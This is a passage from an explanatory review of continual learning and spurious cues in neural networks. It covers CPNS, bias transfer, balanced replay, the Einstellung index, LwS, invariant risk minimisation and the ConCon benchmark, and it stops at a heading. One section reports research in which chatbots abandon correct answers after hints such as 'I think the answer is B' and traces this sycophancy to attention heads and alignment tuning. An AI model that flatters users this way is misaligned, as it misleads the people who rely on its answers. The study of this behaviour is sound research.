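A continuing signal doesn't necessarily make the network learn new attributes. For example, a network might have learned to separate cardinals from jays by colour alone. It labels a cardinal correctly when given the bird's actual features, and changes the label to "jay" if the replacement turns red into blue. This meets both within-task conditions, so the network incurs no penalty even though it has learned nothing about bills or crests.

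The cross-task part is more demanding. Suppose the new extractor also detects only colour, and the method replaces the features of a stored cardinal with those of a tanager. Both birds are red, so the features are identical and the predicted label can't change. A correct prediction then violates necessity, and an incorrect one violates sufficiency. The network is therefore penalised for every such cardinal until its new extractor learns something that differs between the birds, such as the crest. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't require this, because it is already low if the old features alone identify the stored cardinals.

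But that may also be a drawback. If the old extractor already recognises cardinals reliably, it would be useful for the network to keep predicting the same label when the new features change. The cross-task part penalises this redundancy. Its weight has to be large enough that the network learns missing attributes, but small enough that the network doesn't depend unnecessarily on the new extractor.

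Zhang and colleagues delay the cross-task part until a second stage of training on each task. At the start, the new extractor's features are still changing quickly, so an image's nearest neighbours would probably mean little. An earlier version also used staged training, on the grounds that the small network that simulated collisions could not keep up with the new features until they stabilised.

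### The monotonicity condition

PNS is normally hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same case with and without the cause. A patient either takes a drug or does not. Researchers get around this by assuming monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the outcome. For CPNS, the assumption is that no image gets the right label from the replacement but a wrong one from its actual features. If that holds,

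$$\text{PNS} = P(\hat{c} \text{ right}) - P(\bar{c} \text{ right}).$$

In the table, the actual features are right for 85 photographs and the replacements for 20, so the formula gives 0.65. The true value is 0.70. The formula is too low because five photographs violate the condition, and in general it falls short by exactly the share of photographs that violate the condition.

Training on the risk also limits these violations. Each violation counts twice in the risk, once because the actual features fail and once because the replacement succeeds, so their share is at most half the risk, or 0.175 in the example. Zhang and colleagues measured the violations in their trained networks and found that the condition holds only approximately.

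Whether monotonicity holds may not matter much. A classifier, unlike a patient, can be tested on both versions of the same case, so one can count the photographs that meet both conditions without assuming it. A more serious concern is that the replacement features may be unrealistic. Features partway between a cardinal's and a jay's may not correspond to any bird, and the result would then describe how the classifier behaves on artificial features.

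The method is "causal" only in a limited sense, because it intervenes on the network's features and not on attributes of the bird, such as its crest. A high PNS shows that the network's label depends on those features, but not that the features represent the attributes that make a bird a cardinal. Qiu and colleagues intervened at a different point, to cut off the influence of the task on the label.

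### What CPNS improves

On CUB-200, adding CPNS to DER raised final accuracy from 52.9 to 56.9 per cent. On the standard datasets (CIFAR-100 and the two versions of ImageNet), the gains in final accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 2.42 percentage points.

The larger gain on CUB-200, the bird dataset, fits the idea that CPNS helps most when classes share many attributes. But CUB-200 also has far fewer images per class, and an extra loss often helps more when data are scarce. Testing CPNS on a dataset with equally few images per class but clearly different classes would separate the two explanations.

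TagFex shows the opposite pattern. In the table of final accuracies, it beats DER by 2.6 to 5.1 points on the standard sets, a larger gain than CPNS achieves. On the birds of CUB-200, it reaches 54.4 per cent in an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, only 1.5 points above DER. Generally richer features thus seem to help more with ordinary classes, while a loss aimed at the boundary between similar classes seems to help more with birds. The same version also reports that adding CPNS to TagFex raised accuracy from 54.4 to 56.9 per cent on CUB-200 and from 68.2 to 69.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks.

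The gains on the standard sets are small enough that the choice of baseline matters. Zhang and colleagues' figures for DER and BEEF match those in *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* to the second decimal, so they probably come from that paper rather than from new runs. For CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, both papers give DER a final accuracy of 64.35 per cent. Yan and colleagues originally reported 65.34, a difference of about one point, which is as large as some of the improvements.

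For similar ImageNet classes, CPNS also raised the CKA similarity between the extractors' features in the shallow layers and lowered it in the deep ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network reuses shared visual information early on and forms more distinct representations later. This interpretation is plausible, but it is in tension with their criticism of diversity, because CPNS makes the deep features more diverse, as TagFex does. The disagreement is therefore about how a network should arrive at different features.

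Adding the cross-task part without the delay lowered accuracy. An earlier version of the method, which still used gradients to construct the replacements, was tested on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. DER's average accuracy was 75.4 per cent without either part, 75.3 with the within-task part alone, 76.2 with the cross-task part alone, 75.5 with both from the start and 76.9 with both in stages. The within-task part thus did not help by itself, as the example with cardinals and jays would suggest, but it did help once the training was staged.

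Zhang and colleagues also tried CPNS on pretrained models that learn new tasks with few additional weights. Some of these models use prompts, which are short learned inputs, and others use LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. The effects were smaller than with networks trained from scratch, probably because pretraining had already supplied many of the attributes that the loss would otherwise bring out. That would make CPNS less useful in practice, since most new systems now start from a pretrained model.

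Another limitation is the extra parameters and computation these methods need, although much of this comes from expansion itself. On CIFAR-100, DER used an average of 61.6 million parameters with ten tasks and 285.6 million with 50, compared with 11.2 million for a single network. Yan and colleagues reduced the ten-task average to 5.0 million by pruning, and average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. CPNS adds nothing to the network at test time, but in training it requires a neighbour search and a second pass through the classifier for each image.

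The cross-task part also needs stored images, because it compares new examples with old ones. If the memory holds 20 photographs of cardinals, the neighbours and the penalties come from the same 20 photographs that gave the new extractor a weak signal. CPNS can extract more from them than cross-entropy does. But if the crest lies flat in most of those photographs, the new extractor is unlikely to learn it, and the old one can no longer change.

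## How reliance on a cue passes from one task to another

Methods that protect old knowledge can also preserve a network's reliance on old cues. The network may then rely on an earlier task's cue in a later task, even if the later data give it no reason to.

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2024) calls this bias transfer. In its example, a network learns to tell young faces from old ones in photographs of people with blond hair, then black hair, then hats. Age is linked to gender only in the black-hair photographs, where most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. If the network learns to use gender there, it may later label a young man in a hat as old (forward transfer). It may also start to mislabel young blond men it used to label correctly (backward transfer).

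### Measuring reliance on a cue

To study this with spurious cues whose strength they could control, the researchers split CIFAR-100 into tasks of ten classes and turned some of the photographs grey. In each task, five classes had mostly colour photographs and the other five had mostly grey ones. The majority made up roughly 50, 56, 63, 70, 79, 88 or 99 per cent of each class, corresponding to bias levels 0 to 6. Colour provides no information about the class at level 0, but at level 6 it nearly always narrows the ten classes to five. The network received the task's identity at test time.

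The CelebA experiments were domain-incremental. In each task the network classified faces as young or old, and gender was the spurious cue, with the same seven levels. In the two-task runs, one task had faces with closed mouths and the other had faces with slightly open mouths.

The ImageNet-100 experiments were class-incremental. A preprint of the same work, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023), used a naturally occurring cue. Most of ImageNet's pictures of cartons have a watermark, and networks trained on ImageNet tend to label other watermarked images as cartons. The watermark cue had only two levels, since a task either included cartons or didn't. For the 2024 version, the researchers replaced the watermark with random noise, which they added to a chosen share of one class's images and to 1 per cent of the others.

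They measured reliance on a cue with the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR). If $h$ is the classifier and $x^*$ is the image $x$ with only the cue changed, for example from colour to grey, then

$$\text{BMR}(h) = \frac{\text{number of images with } h(x)=y \text{ and } h(x^*)\neq y}{\text{number of images with } h(x)=y}.$$

Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and 20 of those 80 labels become wrong when the cue changes. Its BMR is then 25 per cent.

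Some of these errors would occur without any shortcut, partly because a grey photograph contains less information than a colour one. Plain fine-tuning produced a BMR of 10.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 even when neither task was biased. The evidence for transfer is therefore the difference in BMR between two networks, only one of which was trained on a biased version of the other task.

Changing only the gender of a face is difficult, so for CelebA the researchers used the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA). This is the gap between the network's accuracy on men and its accuracy on women in the same class, averaged over the classes.

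### Forward and backward transfer

Most continual learning methods have a setting for how strongly they protect old knowledge, such as the weight of the penalty in EWC or the size of the memory in replay. To compare methods fairly, Lee and colleagues subtracted intransigence from the usual measure of forgetting. Intransigence is how much worse the network does on each task, just after learning it, than a network trained with plain fine-tuning. A low difference means that the method favours old knowledge (stability), and a high one means that it favours new learning (plasticity).

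In the forward tests, the second task was unbiased and the first was either unbiased or biased at level 6. With plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the biased first task raised the BMR on the second only from 10.7 to 11.5 per cent. The increase was larger with EWC, LwF, replay and PackNet (which reserves some of the network's weights for each task), and it mostly grew as the methods protected old knowledge more strongly.

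Accuracy on the second task was about the same in both cases, so an ordinary test would have missed the difference. With EWC, the features of colour and grey photographs also became less alike as the penalty or the first task's bias increased, so the inherited bias was present in the features as well as the last layer.

A first task at level 2, with a majority of 63 per cent, was enough to cause some transfer. When the second task was also biased, a biased first task made the network rely on colour even more.

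The pattern reversed in the backward tests, where the second task was biased instead of the first. The bias made the network rely on colour in the first task, and the effect was larger for methods that favoured new learning more. It was largest with plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to protect old tasks. PackNet showed no effect, because its predictions for old tasks never change. Adjusting the strength of protection therefore reduces transfer in one direction but increases it in the other.

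Lee and colleagues report two exceptions, one of which is plain fine-tuning on CelebA. It showed no sign of forward transfer, since the gap between men and women in the second task was the same whether or not the first task had been biased. They suggest that networks forget some kinds of bias more easily than others.

The other exception is the backward test with watermarks. The network labelled some images from the first task correctly without a watermark, and the table shows the percentage of these that it mislabelled after the researchers added one.

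| Wrong label | Cartons in second task | No cartons in second task |
|---|---|---|
| An old class | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| A new class other than "carton" | 21.6 | 28.1 |
| "Carton" | 5.7 | – |
| Total (BMR) | 29.4 | 29.4 |

The BMR is the same in both columns because recency bias hides the transfer. A watermark makes an old image harder to recognise, and the network then tends to choose a new class whether or not cartons are among them. When cartons were available, the network assigned 5.7 per cent of the images to them, against an average of 2.4 per cent for each of the other nine new classes, so the watermark had a modest effect in favour of "carton". With noise in place of the watermark, the backward effect was visible in the BMR.

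The forward test with watermarks gives a clearer result. The network learned cartons in the first task and then saw watermarked images from the second. It labelled 4.0 per cent of these images "carton", but an average of only 0.5 per cent as each of the other nine old classes. The "carton" labels are cross-task errors caused by a shared cue, like the cardinal labelled as a tanager, except that a watermark is not part of a carton.

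### Longer sequences

On CIFAR-100, the researchers next added a colour bias to only the first of ten tasks. Colour was uninformative in the other nine, but in most cases the network relied more on colour in the tenth task than one whose first task was unbiased. The difference was largest when the method strongly protected old knowledge.

Bias also built up across tasks in five-task sequences with LwF, where the BMR on an unbiased last task rose with the number of biased tasks before it. Different cues can accumulate in the same network. When age was correlated with gender in one CelebA task and with smiling in the next, the network usually relied more on both cues in a third, unbiased task. With LwF and EWC, reliance on smiling increased most at a medium level of protection. Lee and colleagues attribute this to very strong protection keeping the network from learning the second cue.

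Replay can fail to cancel a cue that points in opposite directions in two tasks, as colour does in Lesort's example of cars and bikes. Lee and colleagues tested this with faces, using a replay memory of the maximum size. In the first task, 99 per cent of the young people were women and 99 per cent of the old people were men. The second task reversed these proportions. When both tasks had the same mix of photographs, the gap in accuracy between men and women was about 3 points. When the first task had only closed mouths and the second only open ones, the gap was 63 points on the first task and 44 on the second.

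The network had evidently learned a different rule linking gender to age for each kind of photograph. It labelled 163 of 250 older women in the first task as young, and 158 of 250 young women in the second as old. Training with so much of the old data in memory is close to joint training, so this failure probably has little to do with the order of the tasks, but it limits what replay can be expected to fix.

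Transfer in both directions also appeared in two more realistic tests. One used satellite images from different years, in which the type of building was linked to the region of the world. The other used two collections of sentence pairs, in which a sentence with a word such as "never" was more likely to contradict its partner.

### A memory balanced by class and group

One response is to remove the bias as soon as the network has learned a biased task. *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023), a workshop paper, reports an experiment that did this after the second of two tasks. The network relied less on colour in that task, but its accuracy on the first task dropped considerably.

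Their remedy, Group-class Balanced Greedy Sampling (BGS), therefore keeps old images for the correction. A group consists of the images with the same value of the cue, such as all the grey ones. If the memory holds $K$ images, and there are $|L|$ classes so far and $|A|$ groups, each combination of class and group gets up to

$$\frac{K}{|L|\,|A|}$$

places. A memory of 2,000 images for 100 classes would thus hold 10 colour and 10 grey photographs of each class. When the memory is full, BGS makes room for a new image by removing one from the largest combination. The network learns the tasks with any existing method, and BGS then retrains only its last layer on this balanced memory, much as Kirichenko and colleagues did after ordinary training.

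The researchers tested BGS on sequences of eight or ten tasks with varying amounts of bias. The label in the CelebA tasks was now blond hair. The table gives results, in per cent, for a memory of 320 images for CelebA and 2,000 for the other datasets. The measure of reliance is DCA for CelebA and BMR for the others.

| Data set and cue | Method | Accuracy, without BGS | Accuracy, with BGS | Reliance, without BGS | Reliance, with BGS |
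|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, colour | LwF | 67.8 | 70.8 | 28.3 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-100, colour | Replay | 67.9 | 66.3 | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| CelebA, gender | LwF | 95.5 | 94.2 | 29.4 | 23.1 |
| CelebA, gender | EWC | 95.0 | 89.7 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet-100, noise | Replay | 31.9 | 33.4 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet-100, noise | LwF and replay | 34.8 | 37.7 | 29.9 | 21.8 |

LwF stores no images of its own, so its higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 with BGS may come from simply having a memory. Replay is a fairer test because its memory is the same size with and without BGS. Adding BGS to replay lowered reliance on the cue by about 7 points and changed accuracy little. Group DRO, which requires the same labels as BGS, did less well on CIFAR-100, lowering LwF's BMR only to 26.1 per cent. BGS reduced reliance in nearly every combination the researchers tried. One exception was Dark Experience Replay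 on CelebA with 320 stored images, where the gap between men and women rose from 26.3 to 28.2 points.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the features may still be biased after BGS, since it changes only the last layer. BGS also needs a group label for every training image, so somebody has to know the cue in advance. The researchers couldn't use it with watermarks because ImageNet has no labels for them.

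BGS can correct reliance on a cue that sometimes disagrees with the class, but not on a partial cue such as the male cardinal's red color. Every male cardinal is red, so no memory can hold equal numbers of red and non-red ones, and BGS can't teach a network to also use the crest.

### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

In psychology, the Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar way of solving a problem keeps people from finding a better one. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, look for a similar effect in neural networks. Their Einstellung Rigidity Index (ERI) compares a network already trained on an earlier task with one that learns the new task from scratch. The index has three components, all measured on classes whose images contain a suspected shortcut.

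The adaptation delay (AD) is the difference in how long the two networks take to reach a chosen accuracy $\tau$:

$$\text{AD} = E_{CL}(\tau) - E_S(\tau).$$

Here $E$ is the number of passes through the new data, $CL$ stands for the continual learner and $S$ for the network trained from scratch. The performance deficit (PD) compares their final accuracies:

$$\text{PD} = A_S - A_{CL}.$$

For the third component, let $\Delta$ be a network's accuracy with the cue visible minus its accuracy with the cue masked. The relative suboptimal feature reliance is then

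$$\text{SFR}_{\text{rel}} = \Delta_{CL} - \Delta_S.$$

If the cue helps the network trained from scratch, a positive value means the continual learner depends on it more. The warning pattern is a clearly negative AD, a PD of zero or below, and a positive $\text{SFR}_{\text{rel}}$. A network with this pattern learns the new task faster and ends up at least as accurate, so it would look successful by the usual measures.

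Gu and Shi trained networks on 8 of CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories and then on 4 new ones. In two of the new categories, every image had a small magenta square in the top left corner. They masked the square by painting it black.

The network trained from scratch was right 62.8 per cent of the time with the square visible and 60.8 per cent with it masked. With plain fine-tuning, the figures were 60.0 and 69.5 per cent. That gives a PD of 2.8 points and an $\text{SFR}_{\text{rel}}$ of −11.5. Results for EWC, an extended version of Dark Experience Replay, and a method that restricts the direction of weight updates were similar. Earlier training had not made these networks more dependent on the square, and they did better without it. (Parts of the paper's discussion give some of these differences the opposite sign, but the accuracies in its summary table imply the signs given here.)

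The harm done by the square is odd, because the square appeared on every image in two of the new categories and on none in the others, so it should have narrowed the choice. The delay is also hard to interpret. The final accuracies were barely above the chosen threshold of 60 per cent, so chance could determine when, or whether, a network reached it. At lower thresholds, the networks with earlier training were usually faster.

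The larger problem is that the square appeared only in the second phase, so the experiment tests whether earlier training makes a network more susceptible to a new shortcut. The index's name suggests that it measures whether an old shortcut hinders later learning, but to test that, the square would have to appear in the first phase too.

Like BGS, the index requires a known cue, because one can't mask a cue without knowing where it is. For unknown cues, Gu and Shi suggest masking the regions that most affect a network's predictions, but they warn that this can introduce errors. For the cardinal and the tanager, that region would probably be the red plumage, and masking it would remove most of the bird.

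### Finding the exceptions without labels

Learning without Shortcuts (LwS) is meant to do the same job as BGS without using group labels. *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* (Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem with ordinary replay. If 95 per cent of the images in a task fit the shortcut, a random sample of 256 will contain only about 13 exceptions. Once the task is over, those images are the network's only evidence against the shortcut.

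LwS finds probable exceptions by their loss. After a few passes through the data, the images that fit an easy cue tend to have a low loss and the exceptions a high one. LwS records the loss of each image after five passes and divides the range of losses into $n$ equal bins. In task $t$, with a memory of $M$ images, each bin gets

$$\frac{M}{t\,n}$$

places. With 1,024 places and four bins, the fourth task could store up to 64 images from each bin, including the one with the highest losses.

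The method also changes how the network learns the current task. Before each task, LwS runs the images through a frozen pretrained network and sorts each class into eight clusters of similar images. The hope is that a cluster will correspond to something like "blond men", although nobody has labelled the men. The network then learns to predict both the label $y$ and the cluster $c$. With $F$ as the feature extractor, $T_t$ as the classifier for the task and $C_t$ as the classifier for its clusters, the loss on current images is

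$$L_{\text{stream}} = L_{CE}(C_t(F(x)),\, c) + w_c\, L_{BCE}(T_t(F(x)),\, y),$$

where $L_{BCE}$ is cross-entropy for two classes. The weight of a cluster with $N_c$ images is

$$w_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[L_{BCE} + \gamma L_{CE}\right],$$

which is its average loss divided by its size, with $\gamma$ setting how much the cluster prediction counts. A cluster of 100 images with an average loss of 1.0 would get 50 times the weight of a cluster of 1,000 images with an average loss of 0.2. Small groups that the network finds difficult therefore have more influence.

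Stored images contribute two further terms:

$$L = L_{\text{stream}} + L_{\text{buf}} + \mathbb{E}\,\|\bar h - h'\|^2.$$

$L_{\text{buf}}$ is the loss for predicting their labels and clusters. The last term keeps the current cluster scores $h'$ close to the scores $\bar h$ that LwS saved with the images.

Capitani and colleagues tested LwS on two sequences of eight yes-or-no questions about CelebA faces, such as whether a person has blond hair or wears a necklace. Gender matched the answer in 95 per cent of the training images. In a third sequence, the question was whether tissue samples contained tumours, and the hospital was the spurious cue. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group in each task, averaged over tasks, with 1,024 stored images.

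| Training | CelebA, first sequence | CelebA, second sequence | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no remedy | 14.9 | 8.1 | 48.5 |
| Dark Experience Replay, extended | 21.8 | 18.0 | 53.4 |
| BGS, with group labels | 55.7 | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| LwS, no group labels | 58.8 | 50.9 | 80.4 |

LwS, which does not use group labels, did about as well as BGS. This is a large improvement, but random guessing would score 50 per cent on these questions. On CelebA, the best methods have mostly stopped the cue from producing the wrong answer, but the network is still not good at classifying the worst groups. LwS's average accuracy over all groups was 71 per cent on both sequences.

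Most of the gain comes from the choice of stored images. Replacing the bins with a random sample lowered accuracy on the worst group in the first CelebA sequence from 57.0 to 17.9 per cent. Giving every cluster the same weight lowered it only from 58.8 to 52.8 per cent.

The method depends on exceptions to the cue in the training data. If every image in a task fits the cue, as with red cardinals and blue jays, a high loss indicates only that an image is difficult or mislabeled. The tanagers show that red alone doesn't identify a cardinal, but they appear after LwS has chosen which cardinal images to keep. A task's share of the memory shrinks later, but LwS can't recover images it didn't store.

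### Inherited cues in pretrained models

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning is also a sequence of tasks, usually without any protection for what the model learned first. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, little or no bias from the earlier task carried over under plain fine-tuning. Early evidence from language models was similar. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that reducing social biases in pretrained models before fine-tuning them on two classification tasks did little to reduce biased behaviour afterwards.

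But a network's reliance on a cue can survive fine-tuning if the new data don't contradict it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined an attention head, a part of a transformer that helps determine which regions of an image influence the result. Before the network had trained on any chest X-rays, this head already responded to annotation text in their corners. It did so on 123 of the X-rays tested, and it still responded on 121 of those after the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. The overall response rate rose from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent. The text correlated with how common the disease was at each hospital, so fine-tuning did not discourage the response.

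Chatbots go through several stages of training, and they often change a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". The hint is not an attribute of a class, but the question of where the reliance comes from is the same. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced how models respond to four kinds of hint. In most models, all four responses depended largely on the same few attention heads, which were already present after pretraining.

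Most of the pretrained models followed hints in plain text. Fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's answers, none of which contained a hint, was enough to activate the heads in chat format too. Fine-tuning thus extended an old response to a new setting without rewarding it there. A final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in almost every comparison.

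*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gives the later stages of training a larger role. It studied seven such biases in five model families and concluded that alignment tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, largely shapes how the model represents them. It also found that the biases did not share a single representation. The two results are compatible if pretraining supplies the heads that pass on a hint's influence and later training changes the representations they act on, but neither shows that this is what happens.

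*Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) describes text-and-image models that, after adapting to a series of tasks without replay, remain accurate on old tasks but no longer use the same evidence for their answers. The paper proposes measuring how much the previous version of the model relied on each kind of evidence and training the new version to keep the same pattern. This should help if the earlier model used the image properly, but it could also preserve any shortcut that model relied on, much as stronger protection of old knowledge did in Lee and colleagues' forward tests.

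## Spurious cues that change from task to task

Protecting old knowledge can preserve a shortcut, but new data might undo it. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath et al., 2024) gives the example of a biologist who trains a classifier on photographs in which every husky stands in snow. In the next batch, the huskies stand on all kinds of ground, but every husky photograph has a watermark. Neither cue works in both batches, so a network that keeps learning might drop each cue as it fails and learn to recognise the dogs instead.

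*Learning Causal Models Online* (2020) considers a linear predictor with a given list of features and calls a feature $f_i$ spurious if $\mathbb{E}[y \mid f_i = 1]$, the average outcome when the feature is present, changes over time. The weight on such a feature keeps drifting as the predictor learns from recent data, so the method tracks the variance of every weight and removes the features whose weights vary most. It doesn't treat the stable features as causal, because they might also fail in situations the learner hasn't encountered. The method also needs the list to contain something better than the spurious features, and a network that has learned only to detect snow doesn't have such a feature.

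### Coloured squares

Lesort tested the hope on deep networks in 2022 with a benchmark called SpuriousCIFAR2, which sorts the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups, means of transport (including horses) and everything else. In each task, every training image has a small square at a random position, and the square's colour depends on the image's group. The next task uses the same photographs with two new colours. The test images have no squares.

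When every training image had a square, a network trained on a single task was nearly perfect on new images with squares but close to chance on images without them. Over a sequence of ten such tasks, the networks sometimes reached good accuracy on images without squares, so changing the colours helped somewhat, as hoped. But accuracy varied widely from one pass through the data to the next, and networks that reached a good solution soon lost it. Lesort therefore reported the average accuracy measured after each task instead of the final accuracy.

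The results changed when only 75 per cent of the images had a square. Plain fine-tuning and replay then did best, ahead of several methods designed to resist spurious cues, and they also did best at 50 and 25 per cent. Even at 75 per cent, a quarter of the images have no coloured square for the network to use. These images don't contradict the colour rule, but their loss stays high until the network learns something about vehicles and animals, so they keep supplying a training signal.

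According to Lesort, plain fine-tuning could perform best in a sequence of tasks because every task contains the same photographs, so whatever the network learns about vehicles in one task remains useful in all the others. However, restricting each task to a fifth of the original classes made little difference.

Dropout, which switches off random features during training so that the network has to use more of them, didn't help. A feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 removed the problem, since pretraining hadn't taught it to detect small coloured squares. Lesort concedes that a benchmark with such an easy fix can't measure how robust a method is.

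### Looking for what stays the same

Some methods use the changes between data sets directly. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which divides the training data into environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

Suppose that colour matches a yes-or-no label 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 80 per cent in another, while shape matches it 75 per cent of the time in both. For a classifier that uses colour alone, the best weight is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ in the first environment and $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4$ in the second, so no single weight is best in both. For a classifier that uses shape alone, the best weight is $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1$ in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore selects shape, even though colour predicts the label better.

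The practical version adds a penalty to the loss $R^e$ of each environment $e$:

$$\sum_e \left( R^e(F) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(wF)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 \right).$$

Here $F$ gives the score directly and $w$ is a number that rescales it. The penalty is zero if no rescaling would lower the loss in that environment.

If the environments come one at a time, the method cannot compare them. With only the first available, a weight of 2.2 on colour is the best possible and the penalty is zero. When the second arrives, the network can lower the weight to 1.4, and the penalty is zero again.

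*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) measured how much this lowers accuracy. Networks had to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images much like those in the test of spectral decoupling, where colour predicted the label well in training but poorly in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that classified perfectly by shape would score 75 per cent, and guessing would score 50. IRM scored 67.5 per cent when trained on two environments together, but only about 10 per cent when trained on them in sequence. EWC and other continual learning methods stayed below 25 per cent.

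Their remedy carries forward a probability distribution over the network's weights. With $L_t$ as the loss in environment $t$, each new distribution is

$$q_t = \arg\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[L_t(\theta)\right] + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_{t-1}),$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as $q$ moves away from the previous distribution. That term becomes infinite if $q$ allows weights that $q_{t-1}$ ruled out, so in theory only weights that suit every environment survive. In practice they use normal distributions, which rule nothing out completely, and the term merely discourages change.

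The best version scored 46.0 per cent with two environments and 31.0 per cent with ten. It clearly didn't follow colour alone, but random guessing would have scored higher. So the changing cue left enough information to solve the problem, and no method recovered much of it once the environments were separated.

To help the invariance methods, Lesort added replay, with 100 stored images per class, so that past tasks could serve as environments. When every image had a square, IRM still did poorly. Group DRO and spectral decoupling beat plain replay, as did IB-ERM, which adds an information-bottleneck penalty to ERM. But the average accuracy stayed below 70 per cent, compared with 96.7 for a network trained without squares. Lack of tuning probably does not explain this, since Lesort tuned each of these methods with about 100 trial runs, although those runs used data with 75 per cent squares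 and had all the environments available at once.

IRM probably fails because the red and green squares in one task don't conflict with the blue and yellow ones in the next. A network could learn a growing list of colours for each group and classify every training image in every task correctly. The penalty would then have almost no effect.

### A rule and three false cues

Busch and colleagues (preprint 2024, conference paper 2025) built the ConCon data set around this distinction between a cue that disappears and one that fails. Each computer-generated image shows four objects that vary in shape, size, material and colour. The network must classify each image by whether it contains both a sphere and a small cube. This rule never changes, but each of the three tasks adds its own cue: first a blue object, then a metal one, then a large one.

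Write $g$ for "contains a sphere and a small cube" and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for "contains a blue object", "a metal object" and "a large object". The data set has two versions, which differ in where the cues may appear:

| Version | Positive images of task $t$ | Negative images of task $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | $g$ and $c_t$, but neither of the other cues | neither $g$ nor any cue |
| Strict | $g$ and $c_t$; other cues at random | neither $g$ nor $c_t$; other cues at random |

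In the disjoint version, a network can classify every image in the tasks so far correctly by answering "yes" whenever it detects any of their cues. Every positive image contains its task's cue, and no negative image in any task contains a blue, metal or large object. With each new task, the network only has to learn one more cue, and it never has to learn about spheres and cubes. This rule is useless on ordinary images because the network will answer "yes" to nearly all of them. If each of four objects is metal or rubber at random, for example, 15 images in 16 contain something metal.

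The strict version rules out that solution. A negative image from the first task can't contain a blue object, but it usually contains something metal or large, which makes the list of cues misclassify it.

To see which rules remain, let $r$ be any rule that is right on every image the strict version allows. The positive images require $r$ to accept every image that has $g$ and at least one cue. The negative images require it to reject every image that lacks $g$ and at least one of the cues. Together,

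$$g \wedge (c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3) \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee (c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge c_3),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The rule is free to go wrong on only two kinds of image: those with a sphere and a small cube but no cue, and those without this pair but with all three cues. Busch and colleagues point out that every such rule either is $g$ or contains $g$ as a part. The true rule is therefore the simplest one that fits all three tasks.

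One can also calculate the lowest score a perfectly fitting rule could get. In a test set of ordinary images, half positive and half negative, with each object's attributes otherwise random, images with a sphere and a small cube but no cue are very rare, and about 37 per cent of the negative images contain all three cues. A rule that got both groups entirely wrong would still score about 81 per cent.

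### What the networks learned

Busch and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 6,000 images per task. They tested it on new images from each task and on a neutral set, in which blue, metal and large objects appear regardless of the answer. The network scored 97.0 per cent when trained on neutral images from the start, so it can learn the rule. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

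| Training | Disjoint, first task | Disjoint, neutral images | Strict, first task | Strict, neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no remedy | 50.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| EWC | 50.1 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Replay, 100 stored images | 100.0 | 50.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
| Replay, all past images | 100.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Joint training | – | 50.0 | – | 95.7 |

In the disjoint version, 100 stored images prevented forgetting almost completely, but the network still learned nothing about the true rule. After the second and third tasks, it answered "yes" to nearly all the neutral images, as it would if it relied only on the list of cues. Joint training failed in the same way, so the order of the tasks wasn't the cause. In both cases, the network could fit the training data using the cues alone.

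The order does matter in the strict version. Joint training reached 95.7 per cent on the neutral images, 1.3 points below training directly on neutral images, even though each of the three tasks had a perfect cue. Replay with 100 images stayed at chance. BGS, which balances the memory by class and cue, did no better, at 49.5 per cent, because the cue always matches the answer within each task and there are no exceptions to store.

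The failure with 100 images is weak evidence about replay in general, because the memory held fewer than 1 per cent of the 12,000 earlier images. Busch and colleagues also tried GDumb, which trains a new network from scratch on the stored images alone. It scored 50.4 per cent, so 100 images are probably too few to learn the rule from.

Keeping all the past images is a much stronger test, and most researchers treat it as the best that continual learning could achieve. By the third task, the network that kept them was training on exactly the same images as the jointly trained network, yet it scored 72.6 per cent on the neutral images, 23 points lower. The standard deviation between runs was 5.8 points, far too small to explain the gap. Busch and colleagues call this insidious continual confounding, meaning that the cues mislead the network only because the tasks came in sequence.

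### Why the complete data came too late

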